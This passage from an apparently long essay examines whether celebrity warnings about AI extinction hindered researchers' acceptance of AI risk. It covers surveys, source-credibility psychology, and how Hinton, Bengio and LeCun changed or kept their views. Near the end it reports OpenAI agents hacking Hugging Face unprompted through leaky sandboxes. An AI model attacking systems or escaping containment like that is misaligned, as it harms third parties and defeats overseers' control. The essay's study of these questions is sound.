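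But journalists did not need Musk to connect AI with killer robots. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, and a picture editor could have used the same still for a review of Bostrom's book. Russell and his co-authors also chose to open their Independent article with a film. The celebrities can be blamed for giving newspapers many more occasions to print such pictures, but not for creating the association.

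### Researchers with something to defend

The celebrities' warnings also threatened researchers' interests. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who had warned of an AI apocalypse, including Musk and Hawking. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that such warnings would make politicians less willing to support AI research.

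Someone who fears losing money or freedom because of a claim has a motive to find fault with it. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay demonstrated this with climate change in 2014. They gave American Republicans the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures but varied the proposed remedy. Agreement with the forecast was 22% when the remedy was government regulation and 55% when it was the free market. By analogy, a researcher who hears that AI is so dangerous that a regulator must be able to stop every laboratory has a motive to doubt the danger. Reading Bostrom would not have given the same researcher that motive.

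Memories of the AI winters may have strengthened the motive. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says that researchers in symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, were wary after those winters and often criticised talk of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks had for a time avoided calling their work AI, partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations.

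This explanation doesn't fit the best-known cases well. Ng and LeCun, who made two of the most quoted dismissals, built their careers on neural networks, while Russell's textbook gives logic and planning a large place. Toby Walsh rejected Musk's alarm but still wanted regulation, and Ng made his Mars remark more than two years before Musk asked the governors for a regulator. Some leaders of the field, including Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz in 2015, responded to the publicity by proposing safety research. Defensiveness probably made some of the replies to Musk sharper, but most of the people who replied had already given other reasons for their doubts.

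By 2025, only 17% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that work on safety often slows important progress and wastes time, though people who held this view strongly may have been less likely to answer.

### Suleyman's "real distraction"

Suleyman was among those who thought the warnings took attention from nearer problems, even though he wanted people to worry about AI. In the Edge essay, he and his co-founders wrote that they had been arguing for years that everyone should think "very seriously" about the safety and ethics of AI. They said that human-level AI was not imminent and would take "a generation of talented researchers". They thought the delay would be useful because it would give the field time to deal with "the many subtle safety and ethical questions that will arise".

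Five months later Suleyman spoke at a Bloomberg conference in London. Business Insider's *Google* quotes him as saying that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". He described AI as a tool whose abilities people limit, as they do with a washing machine or a tractor. He also spent several minutes on slides about impending natural disasters, which he thought were more worth worrying about.

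The two statements are compatible. Someone can want safety research and think that talk of extinction makes it harder to discuss more immediate safety problems. But the tractor comparison depends on people staying in control, which Bostrom disputes. Suleyman also had a company to protect. Google had promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, and after the talk somebody asked who was on it. He would say only that the company would make it public "in due course". That ethical question stayed out of the debate because he did not answer it, not because of Musk's headlines.

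Suleyman returned to the subject in September 2023, when he had left Google and was running a new AI company, Inflection. In *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, Confino (2023) reported him as saying there were "like 101 more practical issues" to discuss, including privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. But in the same interview he also wanted developers to limit AI's ability to improve itself, and suggested that this might need a licence, as handling anthrax does. These limits would address the scenario he called a distraction, because unsupervised self-improvement is the first step in Bostrom's intelligence explosion.

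He explained himself better on a podcast that month, in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*. He expected AI that pursues its own agenda to become a legitimate concern in eight to twelve years and wanted people to plan for it. He objected to "the obsession with superintelligence", which he said was a distraction "if not disservice" to the debate. Many people in policy circles had heard talk of superintelligence and decided the subject was too speculative for them. He found that national security officials listened when he talked instead about how bad actors could misuse AI.

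Suleyman's account is valuable because he had tried both approaches on real audiences, but it is not about practitioners, and he blamed the subject more than the speakers. His example was the paperclip maximiser, a machine told to make paperclips that turns everything within reach into them. He complained that people who had barely heard of general AI knew about the paperclips. That story comes from a paper Bostrom published in 2003, and officials would have found it just as strange if Musk had never tweeted about AI. Some of them got over this quickly. Two months after the podcast, the British government brought 28 countries together at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, including loss of control.

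### Whether the warnings crowded out other harms

Suleyman's claim about distraction can be split into two claims. One is that individuals might worry less about biased algorithms after reading about extinction, and the other is that institutions might spend their time and money differently.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the part of the claim about individuals in three online experiments. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, the experiments had more than 10,000 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In the University of Zurich's April 2025 announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks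 was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments are large and the result is clear, but showing headlines once can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage, and the participants were members of the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says it doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

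People have argued about the effects on institutions more than they have measured them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and questions each supposed effect. For example, it considers ChatGPT a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for any increase in money and hype around AI companies. Even if the talk did cause the hype, the hype wouldn't necessarily take attention from present harms. The paper grants that people could cause some distraction when they talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down current problems. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, similarly concluded that the surge of interest in 2023 had probably not distracted from current harms.

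Distraction would also have to make practitioners less likely to accept AI risk, and that link is indirect. People who study biased or exploitative AI might reject AI risk because they see it as drawing attention away from their work. Something like this happened in March 2023, when Musk and many researchers signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter ignored harms that companies were already causing in favour of hypothetical ones. They objected to the letter's ideas and to the organisation behind it, the Future of Life Institute, and would probably have done so without Musk's signature.

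### What researchers have said about stigma

Very few researchers have said that Musk's name made AI risk embarrassing to discuss, which would be the most direct evidence for this view. Several people have described the embarrassment, but they usually give another cause.

The largest collection of researchers' opinions in their own words comes from Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. In one published transcript, *Interview with cvgig* (2022), Gates asked a computational neuroscientist whether general AI might come from just enlarging current systems. The neuroscientist answered that when someone like Musk says so, it reflects the position of a person who is pouring money into the project and wants it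 to succeed. The neuroscientist thought that someone who sees how much work goes into every small advance would be less confident.

The neuroscientist clearly distrusted Musk as a messenger, but was talking about the speed of AI progress. Later in the interview, Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. "Oh, I completely agree," the neuroscientist said. Distrust of Musk hadn't prevented this researcher from accepting a central part of the case for AI risk when somebody else presented it.

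The other interviews give little support to the idea that the topic had become toxic. At some point, 55 of the 97 said that the same argument was valid. Those who had already heard of "AI safety" were more likely to say so, although bad publicity should have had the opposite effect. Researchers who are open to the argument may also be more likely to look the subject up. Ten talked about the public's view of AI, typically to say that people were misinformed or frightened. The figures are rough because Gates did not ask everyone every question, and the people who sorted the answers did not do so systematically.

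A doctoral student in Tübingen who had discussed AI safety with 100 to 200 academics by 2022 came away with the impression that most of them disliked alarmism. They took the student less seriously when the conversation began with human extinction than when it began with a technical problem. Professors seemed quicker to dismiss the subject than students were, though the student had talked to only a handful of professors. The student also worried that academics might see the whole field as science fiction funded by billionaires. This worry comes closest to the charge against Musk, but the student did not report that any academic had said this.

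Two professors have described the stigma more bluntly, though neither blames celebrities for it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that until quite recently most academics wrote off work on AI risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". The article attributes much of the distance between academics and safety researchers to the safety researchers, who live and work together, publish on their own websites and often skip the conferences where other researchers would criticise them. Krueger has written that some claims on LessWrong convinced established academics that its users were confidently ignorant.

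All of these people spoke in 2022 or later, when memories of 2014 had faded and ChatGPT had changed the discussion about AI or was about to. Krueger, the student and Gates also wanted researchers to take AI risk seriously, which could affect what they noticed and what people were willing to tell them. The scarcity of complaints about Musk does not prove that he did no harm, because the people he harmed most would be hard to find. A student who decided in 2015 that AI risk was a billionaire's hobby, and went to work on speech recognition, would have had no reason to write about it afterwards. But the view that celebrities set back acceptance needs evidence that such people exist, and so far almost nobody has reported being one.

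### The same words from a different speaker

Psychologists have studied how much a message's effect depends on who delivers it since at least the 1930s. Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported the classic experiment in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They asked students in a Yale history course what they thought about many subjects and how much they trusted each source on a long list. Five days later, a guest lecturer gave each student a booklet of four short articles on current controversies. Hovland and Weiss kept the wording of each version of an article the same, but attributed it to a trusted source in half the copies and a distrusted one in the rest. The students then answered questions about their opinions and the facts in the articles, and again four weeks later.

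The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The net change below is the percentage who moved towards the article's position minus the percentage who moved away.

| Question | Trusted source, with share of students who trusted it | Net change | Distrusted source, with share who trusted it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should shops sell antihistamines without a prescription? | A medical journal (95%) | 22.6% | A popular picture magazine (6%) | 13.3% |
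| Can engineers build an atomic submarine now? | The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer (94%) | 36.0% | The Soviet newspaper Pravda (1%) | 0.0% |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | A government planning bulletin (81%) | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist (17%) | −3.8% |
| Will television close cinemas? | Fortune magazine (89%) | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist (21%) | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

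The students learned just as many facts from articles attributed to sources they distrusted, but they believed those articles less. The source mattered most on the submarine question, which is the closest to a warning about AI because it concerns what a new technology can do.

These figures fit the complaint that Musk was a poor choice of messenger, but they don't support the stronger claim that he set acceptance back. On average, even distrusted sources moved opinion slightly in their own direction. Opinion moved against them on only one question, steel, where the −3.8% amounts to one student out of 26. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that without a neutral source for comparison they couldn't tell whether trust had helped one message or distrust had hurt the other. This evidence suggests that a researcher who distrusted Musk would have learned little from him and kept much the same opinions.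 Musk would have done harm only if he displaced a better messenger, so that someone who might have read Russell read Musk's remark about the demon instead.

Hovland and Weiss also found that the difference had disappeared four weeks later, when the net change had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to about 14% for the distrusted ones. Psychologists call the rise a sleeper effect. The students seem to have remembered what they had read but stopped connecting it with the source they had rejected. Later experiments often failed to reproduce the effect, but *Sleeper Effects*, an encyclopedia article, reports that a 2004 synthesis by Kumkale and Albarracín found it reliable under certain conditions, for example if people think hard about the message when they first receive it.

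If the same thing happened with AI, researchers' distrust of Musk would have faded while they still remembered his argument. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a position are so closely associated that thinking of one brings the other to mind. Musk repeated his warning for years, and newspapers put his name in the headline each time, so researchers had little chance to forget who had said it. A sleeper effect is also less likely because few researchers probably thought hard about his remark on pentagrams and holy water.

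Machine learning researchers also know far more about machine learning than the Yale students knew about antihistamines. In 1981 the psychologists Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman presented students with a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students told it would start the following year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those told it would start in ten years responded mainly to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class. Researchers know enough to judge an argument about AI for themselves, which should make the speaker less important to them. But those who agree with Ng that the danger is centuries away have little reason to make the effort, and may well judge the warning by who issued it.

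### Experiments on AI researchers

No published experiment seems to have given AI researchers the same warning under different names. Field came fairly close by randomly assigning the 111 experts one of four texts and having them rate nine statements about AI safety before and after reading. One text was Russell's 2014 essay *Of myths and moonshine*. Another was *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems who, like Musk, was a famous technologist from outside AI research. The other two were a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and a WIRED news article that didn't mention existential risk. Since Russell and Joy wrote different things, mostly about different technologies, the study can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the argument. Only about 10% of the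 people Field emailed took part.

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appeal to researchers. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, 28 researchers with papers at leading machine learning conferences rated several introductions by how much they liked them, how far they agreed and how informative they were. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, was rated highest. The two lowest-rated pieces were by people outside machine learning, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for material by AI researchers. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

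Musk's speeches failed on every one of those points, which seems to support the view that he was the wrong person to persuade this audience, but other results in the ranking fit that explanation less neatly. A recorded talk by Vael Gates, who is not an AI researcher, did better than a piece by Russell, who wrote the textbook many of the raters would have studied. The talk described what other machine learning researchers thought about the risk, which may have made up for Gates's lack of standing. The raters also knew that Gates was running the survey. Readers of the study pointed out that researchers might have preferred Steinhardt's posts, which hardly mention existential risk, because they contained less to disagree with, and that nobody had asked the raters whether they had changed their minds.

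One reader proposed putting different authors' names on the same texts, as Hovland and Weiss had done. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted there would be enough money, time or access to researchers to test it. A simple experiment would give a few hundred researchers one page on why a machine might resist being switched off, with Musk's name on some copies, Russell's on others and no name on the rest. The unsigned copies would provide the neutral comparison that Hovland and Weiss's 1951 study lacked. If readers of the Musk version were less concerned after reading it than before, that would be the first direct evidence that his name could set acceptance back.

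### The letters against autonomous weapons

Many researchers have, however, signed an open letter alongside Musk. The Future of Life Institute published the letter in July 2015 at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Most headlines named Musk and Hawking, but more than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers also signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Russell. LeCun and Etzioni signed too, although both thought Musk's fear of superintelligence was misplaced.

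A second letter followed in August 2017, five weeks after Musk's speech to the governors, when many researchers were still annoyed with him. Fortune reported that 116 people, including Musk, had asked the United Nations to act against weapons that despots and terrorists could use on innocent people. Many signatories had founded robotics and AI companies. Suleyman signed, although he had called existential risk a distraction two years before. Walsh, who had just described the speech as alarmist, helped to organise the letter. Fortune's headline, "Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons", named Musk first, which was the kind of coverage that was supposed to put the signatories off.

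The letters rule out the simplest version of the backlash, in which researchers avoided any cause Musk had joined. They are weaker evidence about researchers' response to warnings of AI risk, because they were easier to sign. Engineers could already build many of the weapons in question, so signing didn't require believing a forecast about superintelligence. AI researchers had also helped draft the letters, and Musk was one of the signatories, not the spokesman.

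Signing also served researchers' interests. The 2015 letter said that most of them had no wish to build weapons and didn't want others to tarnish the field by doing so, since a public backlash could deprive society of AI's benefits. Bengio made the same point in 2017, when he warned that such weapons could "hurt the further development of AI's good applications". A researcher who feared for AI's reputation therefore had reason both to sign the letters and to resent Musk's demon speech. Musk was asking governments to restrain their armies when he spoke about weapons, but his warnings about superintelligence told researchers that their own work might be the danger.

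## The view that the messengers mattered little

Researchers who disliked Musk's speeches may have formed their opinions of AI risk independently of him. Many of them doubted the danger before any billionaire mentioned it, and they gave technical reasons. The most famous of those who later changed their minds did so after AI had improved. If this account is complete, Hawking, Musk and Gates changed press coverage but had little effect on practitioners' opinions.

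### A panel of sceptics in 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft raised the question with his colleagues long before Musk did. As president of the AAAI in 2008, he set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

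That August the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Members suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The members were not worried about moving too fast, and the chairs wrote that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

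Ng and Etzioni had belonged to a group that, five years before Musk's first tweet on the subject, reached much the same conclusion they later defended against him. The group's chairs did not record individual opinions, so either man could have dissented. Etzioni told The New Yorker in 2015 that he had explored the problem in a short paper decades earlier and found it too remote to think about productively. Herbert Simon had wanted researchers to keep a computer's goals in line with human ones, but added, "I am not convinced that this will be difficult."

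The panel was less dismissive than it appears from its summary. Members agreed that more research into predicting and checking how complex systems will behave would be valuable, and some wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion. David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term outcomes, later said he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. But Bart Selman, the Cornell professor who co-chaired the panel with Horvitz, remembered the general mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

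Musk therefore didn't create the scepticism. The panel is weaker evidence that messengers make no difference, because its members were already discounting warnings from outsiders before billionaires were among them. Horvitz and Selman mentioned a sense of urgency among non-experts and cited as an example *The Singularity Is Near*, the title of a best-selling book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and of a forthcoming film. Selman later recalled, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that panel members found them too alarmist.

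### Whether the technical reasons were the real ones

Researchers gave much the same reasons after the celebrity warnings as before them. In January 2016 the journalist Will Knight asked Yoshua Bengio whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", as Musk had put it. Bengio's reply, in Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, did not mention Musk. He said that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe, and that machines learned painstakingly from millions of examples and improved themselves only very slowly, "in very specialized ways". When Knight asked whether people should still think about the eventual consequences, Bengio answered "Absolutely", though the misuse of AI and the loss of jobs worried him more.

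Musk did influence this exchange in one respect, because the question was based on his phrase. Bengio was asked about an accident that might happen soon, and he answered well. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, one reader complained that the interview ignored more distant dangers and suspected that journalists had taken their idea of the subject from a few brief celebrity statements. Even without affecting anyone's reasons, a messenger can matter by determining which version of an argument researchers spend their time rebutting.

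People can also be sincerely wrong about why they believe something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position. Similarly, a researcher who rejected AI risk because it was Musk's cause could have talked about labelled data and believed that was the reason.

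A better test is whether researchers' opinions changed when their stated reasons stopped being true. In 2016 Bengio told Knight that he would say a machine understood language when it could read a paragraph and reasonably answer any question about it. Machines could do that by early 2023, and by then he was changing his mind about the danger. This is good evidence that his technical reasons had mattered to his earlier view, though he had never promised to start worrying once a machine passed his test.

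### The first shift, around 2014

Some opinions changed well before ChatGPT. Selman's slides, from about five years after the panel, describe a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers". He thought the main cause was that machine perception had finally begun to work. He explained that for fifty years researchers had written planning and reasoning programs assuming that something else would give the machine sight and hearing. Once neural networks could do that, many of the older methods became useful in the real world.

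Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, another member of the 2009 panel, told The New Yorker in 2015 that he no longer felt, as he had twenty-five years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's knowledge. Tomaso Poggio of MIT was not persuaded by the improved technology. In October 2014 he predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years to describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand the images.

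Google's announcement came within weeks of Musk's remark about summoning the demon, so it is hard to separate their effects on anyone whose opinion changed that winter. Selman did not list the celebrities among the causes he gave, but he was giving his impression of a whole field and had no survey to check it against.

David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's lab, wrote in the LessWrong discussion in 2016 that Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all "moved on this issue" and that there had been "tremendous progress" in the attitude of machine learning researchers. He didn't say what had caused the change. About six years later, he thought GPT-3 had helped change people's views further.

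### Hinton revises his dates

Geoffrey Hinton had accepted a central part of the case for AI risk by 2015. At a conference at the Royal Society in London that year, he told Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

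The New Yorker's reporter asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because she is biologically wired to respond, but less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton's expectations about timing changed more slowly than his later remarks suggest. In a 2020 interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton*, he said that deep learning would "be able to do everything" but would first need "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "I have suddenly switched my views." He now thought that machines were very close to being more intelligent than people and would become much more intelligent than them.

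He gave his reasons at a conference two days after the news broke. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain. Two things had changed his mind:

- Large language models have far fewer connections than a brain but, by his estimate, know a thousand times as much as a person.
- Many copies of the same model can run on different computers, and when one learns something, "all the others know it". A physicist who wants someone else to understand quantum mechanics has to teach it, which is slow and painful.

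He also said such machines might be dangerous because a system that can set its own subgoals will soon find that getting more control helps with its other goals. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis in plainer words. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he repeated the comparison with a mother and baby that he had used eight years before. His argument about control had barely changed, but he now expected the problem decades earlier than the 2070s, within the lifetimes of people already alive.

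He may remember his earlier position as slightly simpler than it was. According to the New Statesman, he told an audience in 2023 that he had long believed machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. Yet in 2015 he had discussed the control of more intelligent machines and offered a date for AI. He may have been answering hypothetically, or thinking of machines quite unlike the ones he was building.

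None of his reasons involved a celebrity. In a New Yorker podcast interview, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks", but he did not say that those who had worried earlier had persuaded him or put him off. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* (2023), it was the reporter who connected his warning with Musk's.

### Why earlier arguments had not moved Bengio

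Bengio's change of mind is the better documented of the two. In Voices in AI's *A conversation with Yoshua Bengio* (2017), he said that people would "certainly" build machines as versatile as humans, but he refused to say when. He compared researchers to people climbing a mountain who cannot see what lies behind it. Existing ideas might be enough in perhaps ten years, he said, or an unforeseen obstacle might delay everyone for a hundred.

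When the interviewer asked about jobs, Bengio said he expected a difficult transition that might require a guaranteed minimum income. He also described a problem close to the one behind fears of extinction, though he didn't mention extinction itself. He said a computer would sometimes have to compromise between doing its task and "doing bad things in the world", so it would need to know right from wrong. He thought people would manage to teach it, although that would take a while.

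By then Bengio had been hearing the case for AI risk for several years from Krueger, who had written his master's thesis under Bengio's supervision and was already very concerned. "I didn't really pay too much attention to this," Bengio said in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, a podcast recorded in autumn 2023. He had thought the danger was so far away that nobody could do much about it, and that AI would bring many benefits first. This was nearly the same as Ng's argument.

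In 2019, Bengio read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication. Russell was a highly credible messenger. Bengio wrote in his August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that the book made him more aware of the danger and that he understood its arguments intellectually. But it did not change his "fundamental belief" that AI research was on a good course. He thought it was good that some people studied safety, and he continued his own work.

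This may explain why Krueger wrote in 2016 that Bengio had shifted his view, even though Bengio remembered paying little attention. Bengio could have come to think the work was worthwhile for someone else but not for him.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how rarely it failed. GPT-4, released the following March, was better at deliberate reasoning, which he had worked on for years and had expected to be the hardest ability to add. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had mainly used more computing power and more or better data, without discovering a new principle. He had previously thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but was now 90% confident that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

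He reconsidered more than timing. He credited Hinton with a clear explanation of why machines that matched human intelligence would soon exceed it, since computers can pass knowledge to one another many orders of magnitude faster than people can by talking. He also began reading about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. On the podcast he described the effect of the new dates as "one plus one equals two". He had already learned from Russell that safety was hard, and now there might be only a few years left to achieve it.

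Bengio's account is strong evidence against the idea that a better messenger in 2014 would have been enough to win researchers over. Neither a concerned student in his own lab nor Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's leading textbook, had persuaded him to change course. But seeing ChatGPT would have convinced him only that powerful AI was close, and he also needed Russell's argument to understand why that was bad news.

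He doesn't name Musk, Hawking or Gates in the essay. He says he signed the March 2023 pause letter, so Musk's signature on it evidently didn't deter him.

Bengio blames his delay on how painful it is to think that work you are proud of may do great harm. He writes that people instead find "comfort in reassuring arguments". If so, his technical reasons were real but also convenient. He has since become more hopeful. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, he described moving from deep anxiety to working on systems that are "safe by design".

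### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it. Krueger, by then a professor at Cambridge, had suggested making it that short.

More than 100 professors of AI signed, and Hinton and Bengio headed the list. Russell signed, as expected, but so did his co-author Peter Norvig, Richard Sutton's co-author Andrew Barto, and Ian Goodfellow, who invented an influential method for generating images. Horvitz and Selman also signed, fourteen years after they had reported that their colleagues were comfortable.

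The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and critics suspected them of advertising how powerful their products were. That suspicion doesn't explain why a professor with nothing to sell would sign. But signing committed people to less than the headlines implied, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign in good faith. Many respected practitioners were willing to name extinction in public, but few explained when or why they had become concerned, so the list can't show that they all became concerned the way Bengio did.

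They did not speak for the whole field either. Bengio guessed that autumn, laughing, that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to the question had risen from 0.1% to perhaps 5%. He added that most still felt uncomfortable about it.

### LeCun, who saw the same progress

Better technology was not enough to change Yann LeCun's mind. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. Ng and Etzioni also remained unconvinced after ChatGPT's release.

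LeCun does not think large language models are a step towards the machines people fear, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end. He left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next. GPT-4 changed Bengio's forecast but not LeCun's, because LeCun did not see it as evidence that such machines would arrive sooner.

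He repeated the point in Seoul on 12 October 2026, calling the idea of AI taking over the world science fiction, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that outside mathematics and software development, today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. He also said that AI advances gradually in many areas, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. The exceptions he made for mathematics and software weaken his argument, because AI research consists largely of both, and a system would need those skills to speed up its own improvement.

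Timing can't be LeCun's only reason, because he hopes his own company will build much more capable machines. He also trusts engineers to control them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do". He said the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

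LeCun may well be right about the cause. But the unlucky sponsor in Bostrom's example also gets exactly what he asked for. LeCun once expected only very foolish engineers to leave out the safeguards, and he now says that one of the world's leading AI companies has built bad safeguards.

If LeCun's objection in 2014 was that the people giving the warnings were not experts, he should have reconsidered when Hinton and Bengio joined them. Instead he kept his opinion and found new faults in the people giving warnings. He told Forlini that many of those working on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and he called Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher before he ran Anthropic, "deluded". This suggests that some of the contempt for Musk in 2017 resulted from disagreement with him rather than causing it.

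### Could stigma have delayed them?

The reason a researcher became concerned about AI risk in 2023 can differ from the reason they weren't concerned in 2016. Suppose that a researcher in 2015 was mildly curious about AI risk but stayed away because it had become Musk's subject. After ChatGPT made the question urgent, the researcher read the arguments and found them convincing. Asked what had changed, the researcher would truthfully name ChatGPT, and nobody would think to ask why they had stayed away for the previous eight years.

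There was certainly some reluctance to speak. The organisers of the 2023 statement wrote that voicing concern about the most severe risks was still difficult, and that they hoped a short text would make it easier. They did not blame celebrities for the difficulty.

The two most famous converts, Bengio and Hinton, don't fit well with the claim that stigma deterred researchers. Bengio said he first came across the idea about a decade before the 2023 podcast, or around 2013, and he seems to have paid it as little attention before Musk's warnings as after them. Hinton discussed the loss of control with a magazine reporter at the height of the publicity. But both were eminent enough to say what they liked. Stigma would have had more effect on doctoral students looking for a first job, and nobody has collected accounts from several hundred of them.

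Private records could help separate the two explanations. If researchers' emails from 2013 to 2016 contain the same technical doubts as their interviews, the doubts were probably genuine. If researchers were worried in private but dismissive in public, or lost interest in the subject soon after October 2014, stigma becomes a more likely explanation. Comparing countries would also be useful, because researchers everywhere saw the same advances in AI, but newspapers gave Musk more prominence in some countries than in others.

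OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Hinton announced his departure from Google at the start of May. A survey of the same researchers in April and again in June could have shown whether concern rose after the new model or only after a respected colleague had spoken. The statement came out four weeks after Hinton's announcement and eleven weeks after GPT-4, so its date fits either explanation.

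## The view that the messengers helped

People who think the celebrities helped point to 2015 and 2016, when researchers were already signing letters and publishing papers on AI safety, although their best networks had only recently become able to caption photographs. Better technology explains this activity less well than it explains why Bengio and Hinton spoke up in 2023. In their view, the celebrities' fame got people to listen and Musk's money paid academics to work on the subject, both sooner than argument alone could have. Scott Alexander recalled that critics once objected that only internet cranks worried about AI, and that after Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, they objected instead that no real experts were worried.

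### A closed meeting in Puerto Rico

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 70 people met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute had invited them and kept journalists out so that they could speak freely. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI. The nine included Russell and Norvig, DeepMind's three founders, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel six years before.

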